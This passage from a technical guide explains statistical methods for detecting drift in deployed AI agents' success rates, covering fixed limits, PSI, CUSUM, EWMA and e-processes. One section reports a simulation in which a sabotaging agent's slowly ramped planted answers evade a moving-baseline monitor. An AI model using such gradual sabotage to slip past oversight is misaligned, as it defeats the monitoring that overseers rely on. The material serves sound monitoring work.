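Rath's evidence comes from 847 simulated workflows, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate. It also doesn't derive its 0.75 cut-off from the index's normal variation. It uses two other cut-offs, 0.85 for the start of detectable drift and 0.70 for agents that count as having drifted. In the simulation, agents below 0.70 succeeded on 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for those above 0.85. An ordinary chart of the success rate would show a difference that large after a few dozen sessions, so the result gives little reason to expect that the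 index can tell a five-point decline from chance.

Averaging can also hide a large change in one measure. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but it contributes only a fifteenth of the index. In one of the simulated experiments, the untreated agents started with an index of 0.94. If people had begun to intervene constantly and the score for that measure had dropped to zero while the other eleven held steady, the index would have fallen only to about 0.88, well above the alarm threshold.

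The list of measures may still help a team decide what to record, but the team would need to run its own null test before using 0.75 as an alarm threshold.

### Limits borrowed from banking

Banks have much longer experience with a fixed limit on drift. A bank that lends on the basis of a scoring model needs to know whether this year's applicants still resemble the people on whom it built the model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts people into groups, for example by credit score, and compares each group's present share p with its original share q:

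PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q), summed over the groups.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and thresholds of the population stability index to Lewis in 1994. If the index is below 0.1, the population counts as unchanged. Between 0.1 and 0.25, a bank should investigate, and above 0.25 it may need to rebuild its model. A team could apply the same index to the ratings its judge gives an agent, with one group for each rating from one to five.

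Statisticians have criticized these limits for ignoring sample size. In *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, Yurdakul and Naranjo show that when nothing has changed and the original shares are exact, the index averages roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the sample size. With ten groups, that average is 0.018 for a sample of 500 people but 0.18 for a sample of 50, which is already in the "investigate" range.

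Potgieter and colleagues measured the consequences by simulating a million samples for each case. With 50 people in ten groups and no change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of samples. They then simulated a moderate shift, with a true index value of 0.1. The index reached 0.25 in more than half of the samples of 50, but in only 0.03% of the samples of 500.

The same would happen with an agent's ratings. If nothing changed, the index for five rating groups would reach 0.1 on about 29% of days at 50 sessions a day, and on about one day in 2,000 at 200 sessions a day.

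The limits also don't mean the same thing when applied to an agent's success rate. If results are grouped into successes and failures, a fall in the success rate from 85% to 80% gives a PSI of only 0.017. The rate would have to drop to about 72% for the PSI to reach 0.1 and to about 64% for it to reach 0.25, and few teams would wait that long for an alarm.

Replacing the fixed limit with an ordinary significance test can cause alarms over changes too small to matter when the sample is large. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100,000 bank customers. Half were men when the bank built its model, and 50.5% are men now. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly any bank would care about the difference.

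Du Pisanie and colleagues propose judging the size of the change instead. They divide it by the natural spread of the data and suggest treating values above 0.1 as important. For a success rate of 85%, that threshold is 3.6 points. This solves the problem of huge samples but brings back the problem of small ones. With 50 sessions, an unchanged agent would differ from its baseline by that much in more than 40% of checks.

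### The case for a fixed limit

Part of the criticism of the PSI limits is unfair. When the true index is 0.1 and the sample is large, a rule with a limit of 0.25 should not trigger an alarm, because the shift is smaller than the bank decided to tolerate. The missing alarm is a problem only if a shift of 0.1 would do harm, and in that case the bank set the wrong limit. The same reasoning applies when the five-point rule doesn't trigger an alarm for a three-point decline at 1,000 sessions.

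A fixed limit can express a decision about harm. A team may have promised a customer that the agent will complete 80% of requests, or have worked out that below 80% the human staff can't handle the cases the agent gets wrong. Neither limit depends on the standard error. Thresholds based only on noise can be absurdly low. If an agent handles ten refund requests a day and normally completes 85% of them, an alarm set at two standard errors wouldn't fire until the daily success rate fell to about 62%.

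Fixed limits are also easy to audit. Anyone can check from the records whether the score was below 80% and whether the alarm fired. To check a noise-based rule, an auditor has to reconstruct the sample size, the correction for clustered sessions and the state of the baseline on that day. Potgieter and colleagues similarly note that "a shift of more than 5% in any risk category" is clearer than a p-value to people without statistical training.

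Different uses can have different limits. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which a bank sets tighter tolerances for scoring models whose errors would cost it more money. For an agent, that might mean tolerating a larger drop in the quality of meeting summaries than in the accuracy of refunds.

Software engineers already combine a fixed target with a calculation of the noise around it. *Testing SLO-type properties with the confidence sequence method* (2018) deals with service-level objectives, which are targets of the form "this holds x% of the time". In its example, the target is 98% and the measured success rate is 99.3%. The program reports a range of plausible true rates alongside the target, stops when it has enough data, and keeps the probability of a false positive below a limit set by the user. The target stays fixed, and the sample size affects only how confidently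 the program can place the service above or below it.

### Requiring a drop that matters and evidence that it is real

An alert rule for an agent can work the same way, firing only when a drop is both large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. The team sets the first threshold by judging how large a drop would be harmful, and calculates the second from the measured noise.

For the example agent, the rule could require a drop of at least five points that is also at least 1.96 standard errors. With 50 sessions, the noise condition is stricter, and the alarm goes off at a drop of 9.9 points. With 200 sessions, the two conditions require nearly the same drop. With 1,000, the noise condition requires only 2.2 points, so the alarm goes off at five. False alarms stay at or below about 2.5% of checks at every sample size, provided the standard error is right. However, the combined rule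 is less sensitive when data are scarce. At 50 sessions, a true five-point drop sets off the alarm in only 19% of checks, compared with 50% under the plain five-point rule.

This version requires evidence that the agent has got worse, but not that the drop exceeds five points. Potgieter and colleagues favor a more demanding test, in which the data must rule out every change up to the tolerable size. With a 5% error rate, the example agent would trigger the alarm only if it scored 70.7% or lower on 50 sessions, 75.3% on 200, or 77.9% on 1,000. They also nest two such tests with different tolerances to produce green, amber and red results. The demanding test suits a major response, such as switching to another model. It would take too long for an alarm that only prompts an engineer to read some transcripts.

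Under either version, a true drop of exactly five points triggers an alarm at most half the time, because the alarm line is at least five points below the baseline. To catch such drops reliably, a team has to set the alarm at a smaller drop and use the five-point figure to work out how much data it needs. With about 430 sessions, a little over two days of the example agent's traffic, an alarm at 81.6% (a drop of 3.4 points) would catch a true fall to 80% four times in five, with false alarms in 2.5% of checks.

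These error rates apply to a single check. Checking every day or checking many metrics raises the chance of at least one false alarm, so the thresholds have to account for the number of checks.

### When a team can claim that nothing has changed

A day without an alarm is weak evidence that the agent is fine, as the MarginLab case illustrated. To claim that nothing important has changed, the team needs to start from the assumption that something has and test whether the data rule it out. The team does this by setting equivalence bounds, the largest changes in either direction that it would consider unimportant, and checking whether the data exclude any change outside them.

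The usual method, which Donald Schuirmann set out in 1987 for comparing drug formulations, uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a drop as large as the lower bound, and the other checks for a rise as large as the upper bound. In practice, the team can calculate a 90% interval for the change and declare the agent unchanged only if the whole interval lies within the bounds. With this rule, the risk of wrongly declaring the agent unchanged is at most about 5%.

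The table below shows the possible results for bounds of five points either way and an exact baseline of 85%. A negative number in the third column means an improvement.

| Sessions | Score | 90% interval for the drop, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | −4.3 to 14.3 | Undecided |
| 200 | 80% | 0.3 to 9.7 | Probably a real drop, but perhaps a small one |
| 200 | 85% | −4.2 to 4.2 | No change as large as five points |
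| 1,000 | 82.5% | 0.5 to 4.5 | A real drop, smaller than five points |
| 1,000 | 77% | 5.8 to 10.2 | A real drop of more than five points |

Fifty sessions are too few to show that an agent is unchanged at these bounds, because the interval is always too wide for a score near 85%. With 200 sessions, the score has to fall between 84.5% and 85.5% to pass, which happens on about one day in four if the agent is unchanged. An unchanged agent needs about 440 sessions for an 80% chance of passing, or about 870 in each sample if the baseline comes from a sample of the same size.

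Applied to MarginLab's figures, with the baseline treated as exact, the same bounds don't show whether Claude Code had lost more than five points over either the day or the month. The 95% interval for the daily change runs from 22 points worse to 6 points better. For the monthly change, it runs from about 0.2 to 7.8 points worse, so the fall is statistically significant but could be smaller or larger than five points.

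## How do change detectors tell a lasting shift from a bad day?

A team that checks its agent every day needs to know how often an alarm rule will raise false alarms and how long it will take to detect a real decline. Statisticians measure both with the average run length, the mean number of checks until an alarm. This is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the mean detection delay when counted from a real change.

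If the checks are independent and each has probability p of an alarm, the average run length A follows from one line of reasoning. The first check always happens. With probability 1 − p it raises no alarm, and the wait starts afresh, so

A = 1 + (1 − p)A, which gives A = 1/p.

The five-point rule had a false-alarm rate of 2.4% at 200 sessions, so an unchanged agent would set it off about every 42 days. This calculation fails if the checks overlap. A team that recalculates the last 24 hours' average every hour reuses most of the data each time, so its false alarms come in bunches.

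### Judging each day alone

The oldest detector is the control chart that Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. It raises an alarm when a single value falls outside fixed limits. For a fall in the success rate, the rule is

alarm if xₜ < μ₀ − Lσ,

where xₜ is the day's score, μ₀ the baseline, σ the standard error of a day's score, and L usually 3. For the example agent, the limit is 77.5%. An unchanged agent scores below it on 0.135% of days, or once every 740 days.

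If the true success rate falls by 2.5 points (one standard error) and stays there, the alarm limit is still two standard errors below the new rate. The chance of an alarm is only 2.3% a day, so an alarm takes 44 days on average. About 220 extra sessions fail in that time.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* covers a chart with limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. It gives an average of 370 scores between false alarms and 43.89 scores to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The first figure is half the 740 for a chart with only a lower limit, because high scores also cause false alarms. The second is almost the same for both charts, because an agent that has got worse almost never scores above the upper limit.

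The chart is slow because each day's comparison ignores earlier scores. A week of scores around 82% is much stronger evidence of a lasting shift than one such day, but no single score in that week crosses the line. Some factories add rules that trigger an alarm after a run of points on the same side of the baseline. According to the chapter, these rules also make false alarms much more frequent.

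### Adding up small shortfalls

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed accumulating the evidence instead. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far each score falls short of the baseline, after subtracting a small allowance:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − xₜ) − K), with an alarm when Sₜ > H.

The allowance K, also called the reference value, is normally half the fall the team wants to detect quickly. If the agent is unchanged, the sum drops by K on an average day, though never below zero. If the agent's true rate has fallen by more than K, the sum tends to rise until it crosses the limit H.

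The usual settings for detecting a fall of one standard error are K = 0.5 and H = 5 standard errors, which are 1.25 and 12.5 points here. The daily step then simplifies to adding 83.75 minus the score. The scores below are invented, for an agent whose true rate falls to 82.5% on day 4. The last column is for the weighted average, which is explained later.

| Day | Score | Added to the sum | CUSUM | Weighted average |
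|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 86.5% | −2.75 | 0 | 84.8% |
| 3 | 84.0% | −0.25 | 0 | 84.7% |
| 4 | 83.0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 84.3% |
| 5 | 80.5% | 3.25 | 4.00 | 83.6% |
| 6 | 84.5% | −0.75 | 3.25 | 83.7% |
| 7 | 81.0% | 2.75 | 6.00 | 83.2% |
| 8 | 82.5% | 1.25 | 7.25 | 83.1% |
| 9 | 81.0% | 2.75 | 10.00 | 82.6% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 0.25 | 10.25 | 82.8% |
| 11 | 80.5% | 3.25 | 13.50 | 82.4% |

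The alarm goes off on day 11, the eighth day of the decline. No score in the table is as low as 80%, so neither the five-point rule nor the Shewhart chart would have fired. The sum also gives a rough date and size for the change. It was last at zero on day 3, and scores have averaged 82.1% since.

If an outage pulls a single day's score down to 78%, the sum rises by only 5.75, less than half the limit, and about five ordinary days bring it back down. If the sum starts at zero, one day's score would have to be below 71.25% to set off the alarm. Two outages in a week could bring the sum close to the limit, which seems reasonable because that many are worth investigating.

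According to average run lengths SAS publishes for these settings, a CUSUM that checks only for falls averages 931 days between false alarms and takes an average of 10.4 days to detect a fall of one standard error. With the same 200 sessions a day, the Shewhart chart takes more than four times as long to detect that fall and gives more false alarms.

The textbook chapter describes a "headstart" for when a team may suspect that a repair did not remove the fault. The sum restarts at half the limit instead of zero. In a CUSUM that watches both directions, this cuts the average time to detect a remaining one-standard-error fault from 10.4 checks to 6.35. The average run to a false alarm shortens only from 465 checks to 430.

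### Giving recent days more weight

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, blends each new score into the previous average:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, starting from z₀ = μ₀.

With λ = 0.2, today's score has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. After the first few days, the alarm limit settles at

μ₀ − Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)).

The textbook chapter uses L = 2.938, which puts the example agent's limit at about 82.5%. In the table above, the weighted average crosses this limit on day 11, the same day the CUSUM crosses its own. Setting λ to 1 gives the Shewhart chart. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* relates λ to the length w of an ordinary moving average by λ = 2/(w + 1), so a λ of 0.2 produces limits like those of a nine-day average.

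The next table compares the detectors on the example agent. The Shewhart figures come from the normal distribution, and the others come from the published tables. The EWMA has limits on both sides, so its first figure would roughly double if only false alarms about falls in the metric were counted.

| True fall | Shewhart, falls only | CUSUM, falls only | EWMA, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 741 days | 931 | 465 |
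| 1.25 points | 161 | 38 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 7.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

For small falls, the CUSUM and the EWMA are nearly interchangeable, and a team can reasonably pick whichever its engineers find easier to explain. The Shewhart chart is faster for falls of 7.5 points or more, so many factories run it alongside a CUSUM. For the example agent, the pair would give a false alarm about every 410 days, or slightly less often because some false alarms would coincide.

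### The same detector in drift-detection software

Engineers who look for a drift detector in a machine-learning library will probably find the Page–Hinkley test. It adds up the shortfalls without stopping at zero and compares the total with its own lowest value so far:

The detector's statistic on day t is Uₜ = Tₜ − min(T₀, …, Tₜ), where Tₜ is the sum of (μ₀ − xᵢ − K) from day 1 through day t and T₀ = 0.

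In the worked example, the raw total is 12.25 on day 11, and its lowest value was −1.25 on day 3. The difference, 13.5, equals the CUSUM's value. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out this equivalence in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* and describe how two research communities have used the same method differently.

In quality control, the baseline μ₀ is a target or an estimate from an earlier period of normal operation. Drift-detection papers mostly use the average of all observations so far, including those after the change. If the example agent has 30 days of history when its success rate falls, then ten days later the baseline will have moved a quarter of the way to the new rate. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a version with a forgetting factor, which gives old deviations less weight but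 doesn't restore the original baseline.

Franck and colleagues also found little or no discussion of normal variation in the drift literature, yet the limit has no meaning without it. CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, sets the allowance to 0.005 and the limit to 50 by default, whatever the metric. Suppose a team records the example agent's daily failure rate as a fraction, and the rate rises from 0.15 to 0.175. The sum grows by at most 0.02 a day, so the alarm would take at least 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. If the team recorded the same rates as 15 and 17.5, the alarm would take about 20 days. Neither delay was chosen to suit the agent, so a team should replace the defaults with multiples of its own measured standard error.

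### How fast any detector can be

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits Lorden with the first theory of the worst-case detection delay, in 1971. Lorden's result says that if a detector's average run length to a false alarm is at least γ, then for large γ its worst-case delay can't be much shorter than

log(γ)/I,

and that Page's CUSUM reaches this limit. I is the information in each observation, meaning how strongly an average observation after the change favors the new state over the old one. Formally, it is the expected value of log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) after the change, where f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities of the score x before and after it. For a normally distributed score that shifts by δ standard errors, I = δ²/2, so one day of the example agent's traffic carries half a unit of information about a 2.5-point fall.

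Because the CUSUM's delay grows with the logarithm of its average run length, making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Doubling the average run length should add log(2)/0.5, or 1.4 days. In SAS's table, raising the CUSUM's limit from 5 to 6 standard errors makes false alarms 2.7 times rarer and adds 1.99 days to the delay, close to the formula's 2.02. Halving the Shewhart chart's false alarms would add much more, lengthening its average delay from 44 days to 73.

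The result is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. With γ = 931, the formula gives 13.7 days, which is longer than the 10.4 days the CUSUM takes. The formula is therefore a good guide to how delay changes with γ, but a real alert rule can have a shorter delay than it predicts. It also overstates how much longer smaller changes take to detect. By the formula, halving the fall to be detected would quadruple the delay, but in SAS's tables, a CUSUM tuned to the smaller fall takes 28.8 days, a little under three times as long, with somewhat more frequent false alarms.

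*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reports a later proof by George Moustakides that the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for any chosen run length γ, provided the observations are independent and the team knows the distributions before and after the change. The proof covers only worst-case delay. In the paper's simulations, a rival method that sums the evidence over all possible starting dates was faster on average than the CUSUM when the change came some time after monitoring began.

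Teams rarely know the exact score distribution before or after a change. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves a matching limit on detection delay for scores known only to lie within fixed bounds, such as a judge's ratings from one to five. The delay still grows with log(γ), but *I* now measures the distance between the new distribution and the unchanged distribution that is hardest to tell from it.

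A detector with a long average run length can still raise a false alarm early, a caution the SAS manual attributes to the statistician Stephen Crowder. The Shewhart chart with a 740-day average has an 11% chance of a false alarm in its first 90 days. A rule that fired on the first day half the time, and otherwise waited about four years, would have the same average. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, studies a stricter requirement, that the chance of a false alarm within the first n checks never exceed n/γ. Detectors that meet it can be built from e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that a team may check at any time.

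### Pass-or-fail scores and an uncertain baseline

The published tables assume normally distributed scores, independent days and an exactly known baseline. Agent data satisfy none of these completely.

The first assumption, that daily scores follow a normal curve, causes the least error on a full day's traffic. A success rate of 85% has more room to fall than to rise, so very low scores are more common than the normal curve predicts. Because successes are whole numbers, the Shewhart chart fires at 154 or fewer out of 200 sessions. That happens on average every 557 days if nothing has changed and every 35 days after the 2.5-point fall, compared with 740 and 44 days under the normal curve. With only ten refund requests a day, the same three-standard-error rule gives a false alarm every 101 days on average.

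A CUSUM can avoid the approximation by using each session's result. Its general form is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))).

To detect a fall from 85% to 82.5%, the detector adds log(0.825/0.85), or −0.030, for each success and log(0.175/0.15), or 0.154, for each failure. Halme and Koivunen show that with a limit of b, the average run length is at least eᵇ. This bound can be loose. The daily CUSUM above applies the same log-ratio formula to a normal score with b = 5, which guarantees an average of only 148 days, while the true figure is 931. Simulating the unchanged agent gives a better limit.

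The formula can also adjust for task difficulty. Franck and colleagues build on a chart that Stefan Steiner and colleagues designed in 2000 for surgical outcomes, which adjusted for how ill each patient was. An agent team would need a predicted chance of failure for every session. If the chart is set to detect a 20% rise in the odds of failure, such as a fall in the success rate from 85% to 82.5%, failing a task with a 2% predicted risk adds 0.180 to the sum, while failing one with a 50% risk adds only 0.088. A week of hard requests would then cause less of a false signal, as long as the predictions were accurate.

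Errors in the baseline matter more for a CUSUM than for a Shewhart chart, because a CUSUM adds the same error every day. A baseline averaged over 16 days is typically off by a quarter of a day's standard error, or 0.6 points. If it is too high by that amount, the CUSUM gives a false alarm every 142 days on average instead of every 931, according to SAS's table. For the Shewhart chart, the average time between false alarms falls from 740 days to 336.

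One remedy is to widen the limits to allow for a poor estimate. A method by Axel Gandy and Jan Terje Kvaløy, demonstrated in the textbook chapter, resamples the baseline data to find limits that achieve the intended run length with 90% probability. With 100 baseline observations, this raised the EWMA's multiplier from 2.938 to 3.384. An agent scored daily would need more than three months to produce 100 observations, and few agents stay unchanged that long.

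### Days that resemble each other

Xie argues that interactions with a deployed language model shouldn't be treated as independent, because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change and tools create feedback loops. If such effects last more than a day, one low score tends to follow another, and a CUSUM adds them up as if they were a lasting decline. If the correlation between one day's score and the next is just 0.2 and fades over the following days, the example CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once every 200 days, by a rough calculation, instead of once every 931.

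Averaging over longer blocks reduces the false alarms that correlated samples cause. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tested a Page–Hinkley detector on wireless data, where neighboring samples are strongly correlated. The detector fired about ten times too often when applied to every sample, so the researchers ran it on averages of 100 samples. They set the alarm threshold using 20 recordings that contained no change and were not used in the evaluation. A team monitoring an agent can do the same with stored scores from a stable period, although it will have far less data.

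Weekly cycles are a predictable form of dependence between measurements. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no trend over the 6,930 answers, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages. The combined rhythms spanned 14 points on a 100-point scale.

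The effect on a daily alarm would be smaller, since averaging over a full day smooths out most of the variation within it. The two slowest rhythms, with periods of roughly a week, each moved the score by about 1.5 points either way. Adding them to the example agent's chance variation would raise its daily standard deviation from 2.5 to about 2.9 points. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power when demand is high. They didn't observe this directly, and they tested only one task on one older model.

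Results from agents are less clear. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 agents on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. The agents answered faster at the weekend, but their average scores stayed relatively stable. Five days are too few to detect a cycle that moves scores by only a point or two.

Users can cause larger cycles, as with the agent that got harder requests every Monday. If its true rate fell to 80% on those days, the Shewhart chart would fire on about one Monday in six. If the team has enough weeks of data to estimate each weekday's usual deviation, subtracting it before running the detector removes a stable cycle.

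### When more traffic brings more false alarms

More sessions shrink the standard error from the simple binomial formula, but they don't reduce the daily shifts in the true success rate listed under servers and tools in the noise budget. On a busy agent, limits based on that formula can therefore become much narrower than the score's normal variation.

Suppose again that those shifts have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a team ignores them and sets a Shewhart limit at three binomial standard errors, it gets the following results when nothing lasting has changed.

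| Sessions a day | Binomial standard error | Actual standard deviation | Mean time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 points | 3.2 | 107 days |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 7.5 days |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.8 days |

David Laney, a quality engineer, published a correction for this problem in 2002. The team first converts each day's score into a z-score, its distance from the baseline in binomial standard errors. It then averages the absolute differences between consecutive days' z-scores and divides by 1.128, which gives an estimate of their standard deviation, σ_z. The corrected limit is

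μ₀ − 3 × (binomial standard error) × σ_z.

If the binomial formula is right, σ_z is close to 1 and the limit barely changes. For the agent with 20,000 sessions, σ_z is about 8, which lowers the limit from 84.2% to 79%. The limit for the agent with 200 sessions would be 75.3%, so 100 times the traffic raises it by less than four points.

The correction makes the limits too narrow when consecutive days resemble each other, because the differences between them are too small. It also treats all ordinary daily movement as acceptable. If the success rate drops by several points whenever one server region is busy, users experience real failures, and an engineer might do better to fix the region than to widen the limits.

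A CUSUM needs the same adjustment. In the noise budget, the example agent's total daily standard deviation was 3.9 points. If K and H are still set for a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the CUSUM will give a false alarm about every two months. Resetting both for 3.9 points restores the average of 931 days between false alarms if the extra variation is independent from day to day, but the 2.5-point fall then takes about 23 days to detect instead of 10.

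### When the agents are supposed to change

All these detectors assume that normal behavior stays the same. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied a case in which it changes. They simulated five agents that learned by questioning one another, each with a small OpenAI model and its own memory of questions and answers. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed as the simulated world changed, and the other 40 had fixed answers.

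At each step, Helm and colleagues asked every agent the same questions, converted the answers into vectors, and measured how far each agent's answers were from the other agents' answers and from answers at other times. They reduced these distances to one number describing the state of the whole group, and set Shewhart limits on that number rather than on a success rate.

When the researchers calculated the limits from steps 100 to 300 and kept them fixed, the metric drifted outside them and the chart raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning new facts. Agents that never replaced stored information would not have set off the alarms, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, the level of guessing. Most of the false alarms disappeared when the researchers recalculated the limits from the latest 200 steps.

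The moving baseline also made the chart worse at catching gradual changes. From step 400, one agent began giving a planted phrase instead of real answers. When it reached its full rate of 75% within ten steps, the chart raised an alarm at once. When the increase took 800 steps, the limits moved along with the group's behavior and the monitored number stayed mostly inside them, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined. In 100 further simulations of each case, which used a simple substitute for the language model to save money, the slow attack was nearly indistinguishable from no attack when the limits were widest.

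Helm and colleagues also prove that once a moving baseline consists entirely of data from after a lasting shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. For the example agent, a Shewhart chart with a 14-day moving baseline would have only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the 2.5-point fall during the two weeks before the baseline fully reflected it. A CUSUM would accumulate the deviations from those two weeks, but afterwards its baseline would also be 82.5%.

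One paper conjectures that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack. Its proof covers only detectors with a moving baseline and assumes independent observations, which its own simulation doesn't produce. The paper also calculates the group's number using data from all time steps, including later ones that a live monitor wouldn't have.

The dilemma is probably milder for a team that tracks success. Helm and colleagues' metric responds to any change in the answers, good or bad, so learning and sabotage can produce similar readings. An agent that learns useful facts should complete more tasks, so a CUSUM set to detect only drops from a fixed 85% success rate would stay near zero. A fixed baseline can still cause false alarms if the requests get harder, but it won't drift downward as an agent gets worse.

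## What happens when many metrics are checked all the time?

Suppose a team tests the example agent's latest scores every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

If the team runs the same test on 20 metrics, it should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a day. If the metrics were independent, about 64% of days would have at least one. But an agent's metrics are rarely independent, because a failed session often also leads to an escalation and a low rating from the judge. The average is still one false alarm a day, but several tend to occur together, with quiet days in between. The team can then mistake chance variation for a real fault because several metrics raised alarms on the same day.

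### Stopping at the first bad result

If the team tests all the data since the last release each evening, instead of only the latest day's, the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly because each total overlaps with the previous one. For a two-sided 5% test, the risk still reaches about 28% after 30 evenings, and it would approach 100% if the team went on forever. A 5% test limits false alarms on an evening chosen in advance. Someone who stops at the first bad result is reacting to the most extreme result so far, which after 30 evenings is usually much further from the baseline than a typical one.

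Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated an extreme case of repeated checking. In each of 100 runs, they drew two streams of numbers from the same distribution and tested for a difference after every new pair, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests designed for a single look wrongly found a difference in 64 and 57 of the runs. A sequential test, which allows for repeated looks, never did. Its 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers an endless stream, so a shorter run should produce fewer errors.

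Lindon and two colleagues saw developers make this mistake in canary tests at Netflix, where all three worked. In a canary test, a small random group of users gets a new software version while a comparable group keeps the old one. Developers ran Netflix's single-look tests repeatedly to catch faults early. The researchers warn that the resulting false alarms erode trust in the test and send developers looking for faults that don't exist.

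With the sequential test, Netflix could check after every observation. In one canary test, it took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. In another, a bug prevented playback on multiple devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The old approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. These are two successes picked as case studies, so they don't show how often the test misses a fault. The test for successful starts also assumes a steady pattern of use, which is doubtful for long tests on rarely used devices. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* develops tests for counts whose rates vary over time.

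Netflix's speed also depends on its enormous traffic. A canary test on the example agent would need 800 to 900 sessions in each group to detect a five-point fall in success rate, even if the results were checked only once. If each version got half of the 200 daily sessions, that would take eight or nine days.

Spotify uses group sequential tests, which divide the permitted error among a series of looks at the data. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* recommends choosing a method by whether data arrive in batches or continuously and whether the team can estimate the largest sample it will collect. A two-week trial of a new prompt, with one batch of scores a day, would suit a group sequential test. Ongoing monitoring has no planned end, so it needs an error guarantee that holds for any number of looks.

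### A bet against "no change"

An e-process offers such a guarantee. It works like a gambler who starts with $1, never borrows, and bets that the agent has got worse. Each session multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(μ₀ − x),

where x is the session's score, μ₀ is the baseline and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the score is known. With a baseline of 0.85 and a bet of 0.4, a failure (x = 0) multiplies the wealth by 1.34 and a success (x = 1) by 0.94. If the agent is unchanged, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.34 + 0.85 × 0.94 = 1, so the game is fair. If the agent has improved, the gambler loses on average. The expected wealth grows only if the agent has got worse.

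| Session | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.94 | $0.94 |
| 2 | Failure | 1.34 | $1.26 |
| 3 | Success | 0.94 | $1.18 |
| 4 | Success | 0.94 | $1.11 |
| 5 | Failure | 1.34 | $1.49 |
| 6 | Failure | 1.34 | $2.00 |

Three failures in six sessions double the wealth, but that is weak evidence. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the alarm goes off at 1/0.05, or $20. The limit comes from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If nothing has got worse, then

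P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose each gambler stops on reaching $20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is at most the starting $1. If more than one gambler in 20 reached $20, their money alone would push that average above $1. The inequality covers the highest point the wealth ever reaches, so it holds however often anyone checks.

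The guarantee covers only false alarms. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) points out that a valid e-process can have no power to detect anything. For example, a gambler who always bets zero never raises any alarm. Betting too much is also a problem. A bet of λ = 0.4 multiplies the wealth by six on a day at 80%, so two such days trigger an alarm. But it adds only 3% on a day at 82.5%, because the bet is too large for such a small advantage. A bet of 0.2 would add 60% on a day at 82.5% and still quadruple the wealth on a day at 80%.

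The team doesn't have to guess how large the fall will be. It can split the dollar across several bet sizes, and the total is still an e-process. It can also adjust the bet based on earlier results, as *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) does, provided that no bet depends on the score that will settle it.

Scores must lie within known bounds, but they don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve. The expected score of each session, given everything seen so far, must also be no lower than the baseline. Server trouble breaks this second condition. In the noise budget, the agent's true success rate shifts by about two points from day to day. On a low day, the gambler wins session after session and the gains compound. With a bet of 0.4, the average multiplier for a whole day rises from 1 to about 3.6, so the guarantee no longer holds.

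The team can restore it by betting once a day on the day's average score, if low days don't predict further low days. This makes detection much slower, because the bet can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7. A larger bet would take the wealth below zero on a day when every session succeeds. With a bet of 6, a day at 80% multiplies the wealth by only 1.3, so if the true rate falls to 80%, an alarm takes about 13 days, compared with about two for session-by-session bets.

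An error in the baseline can also make the bets unfair and cause false alarms. Li's monitor of product quality therefore bets against a level 0.05 below the measured baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. This margin protects against false alarms, but the monitor can't reliably detect falls smaller than 0.05.

### When the change comes late

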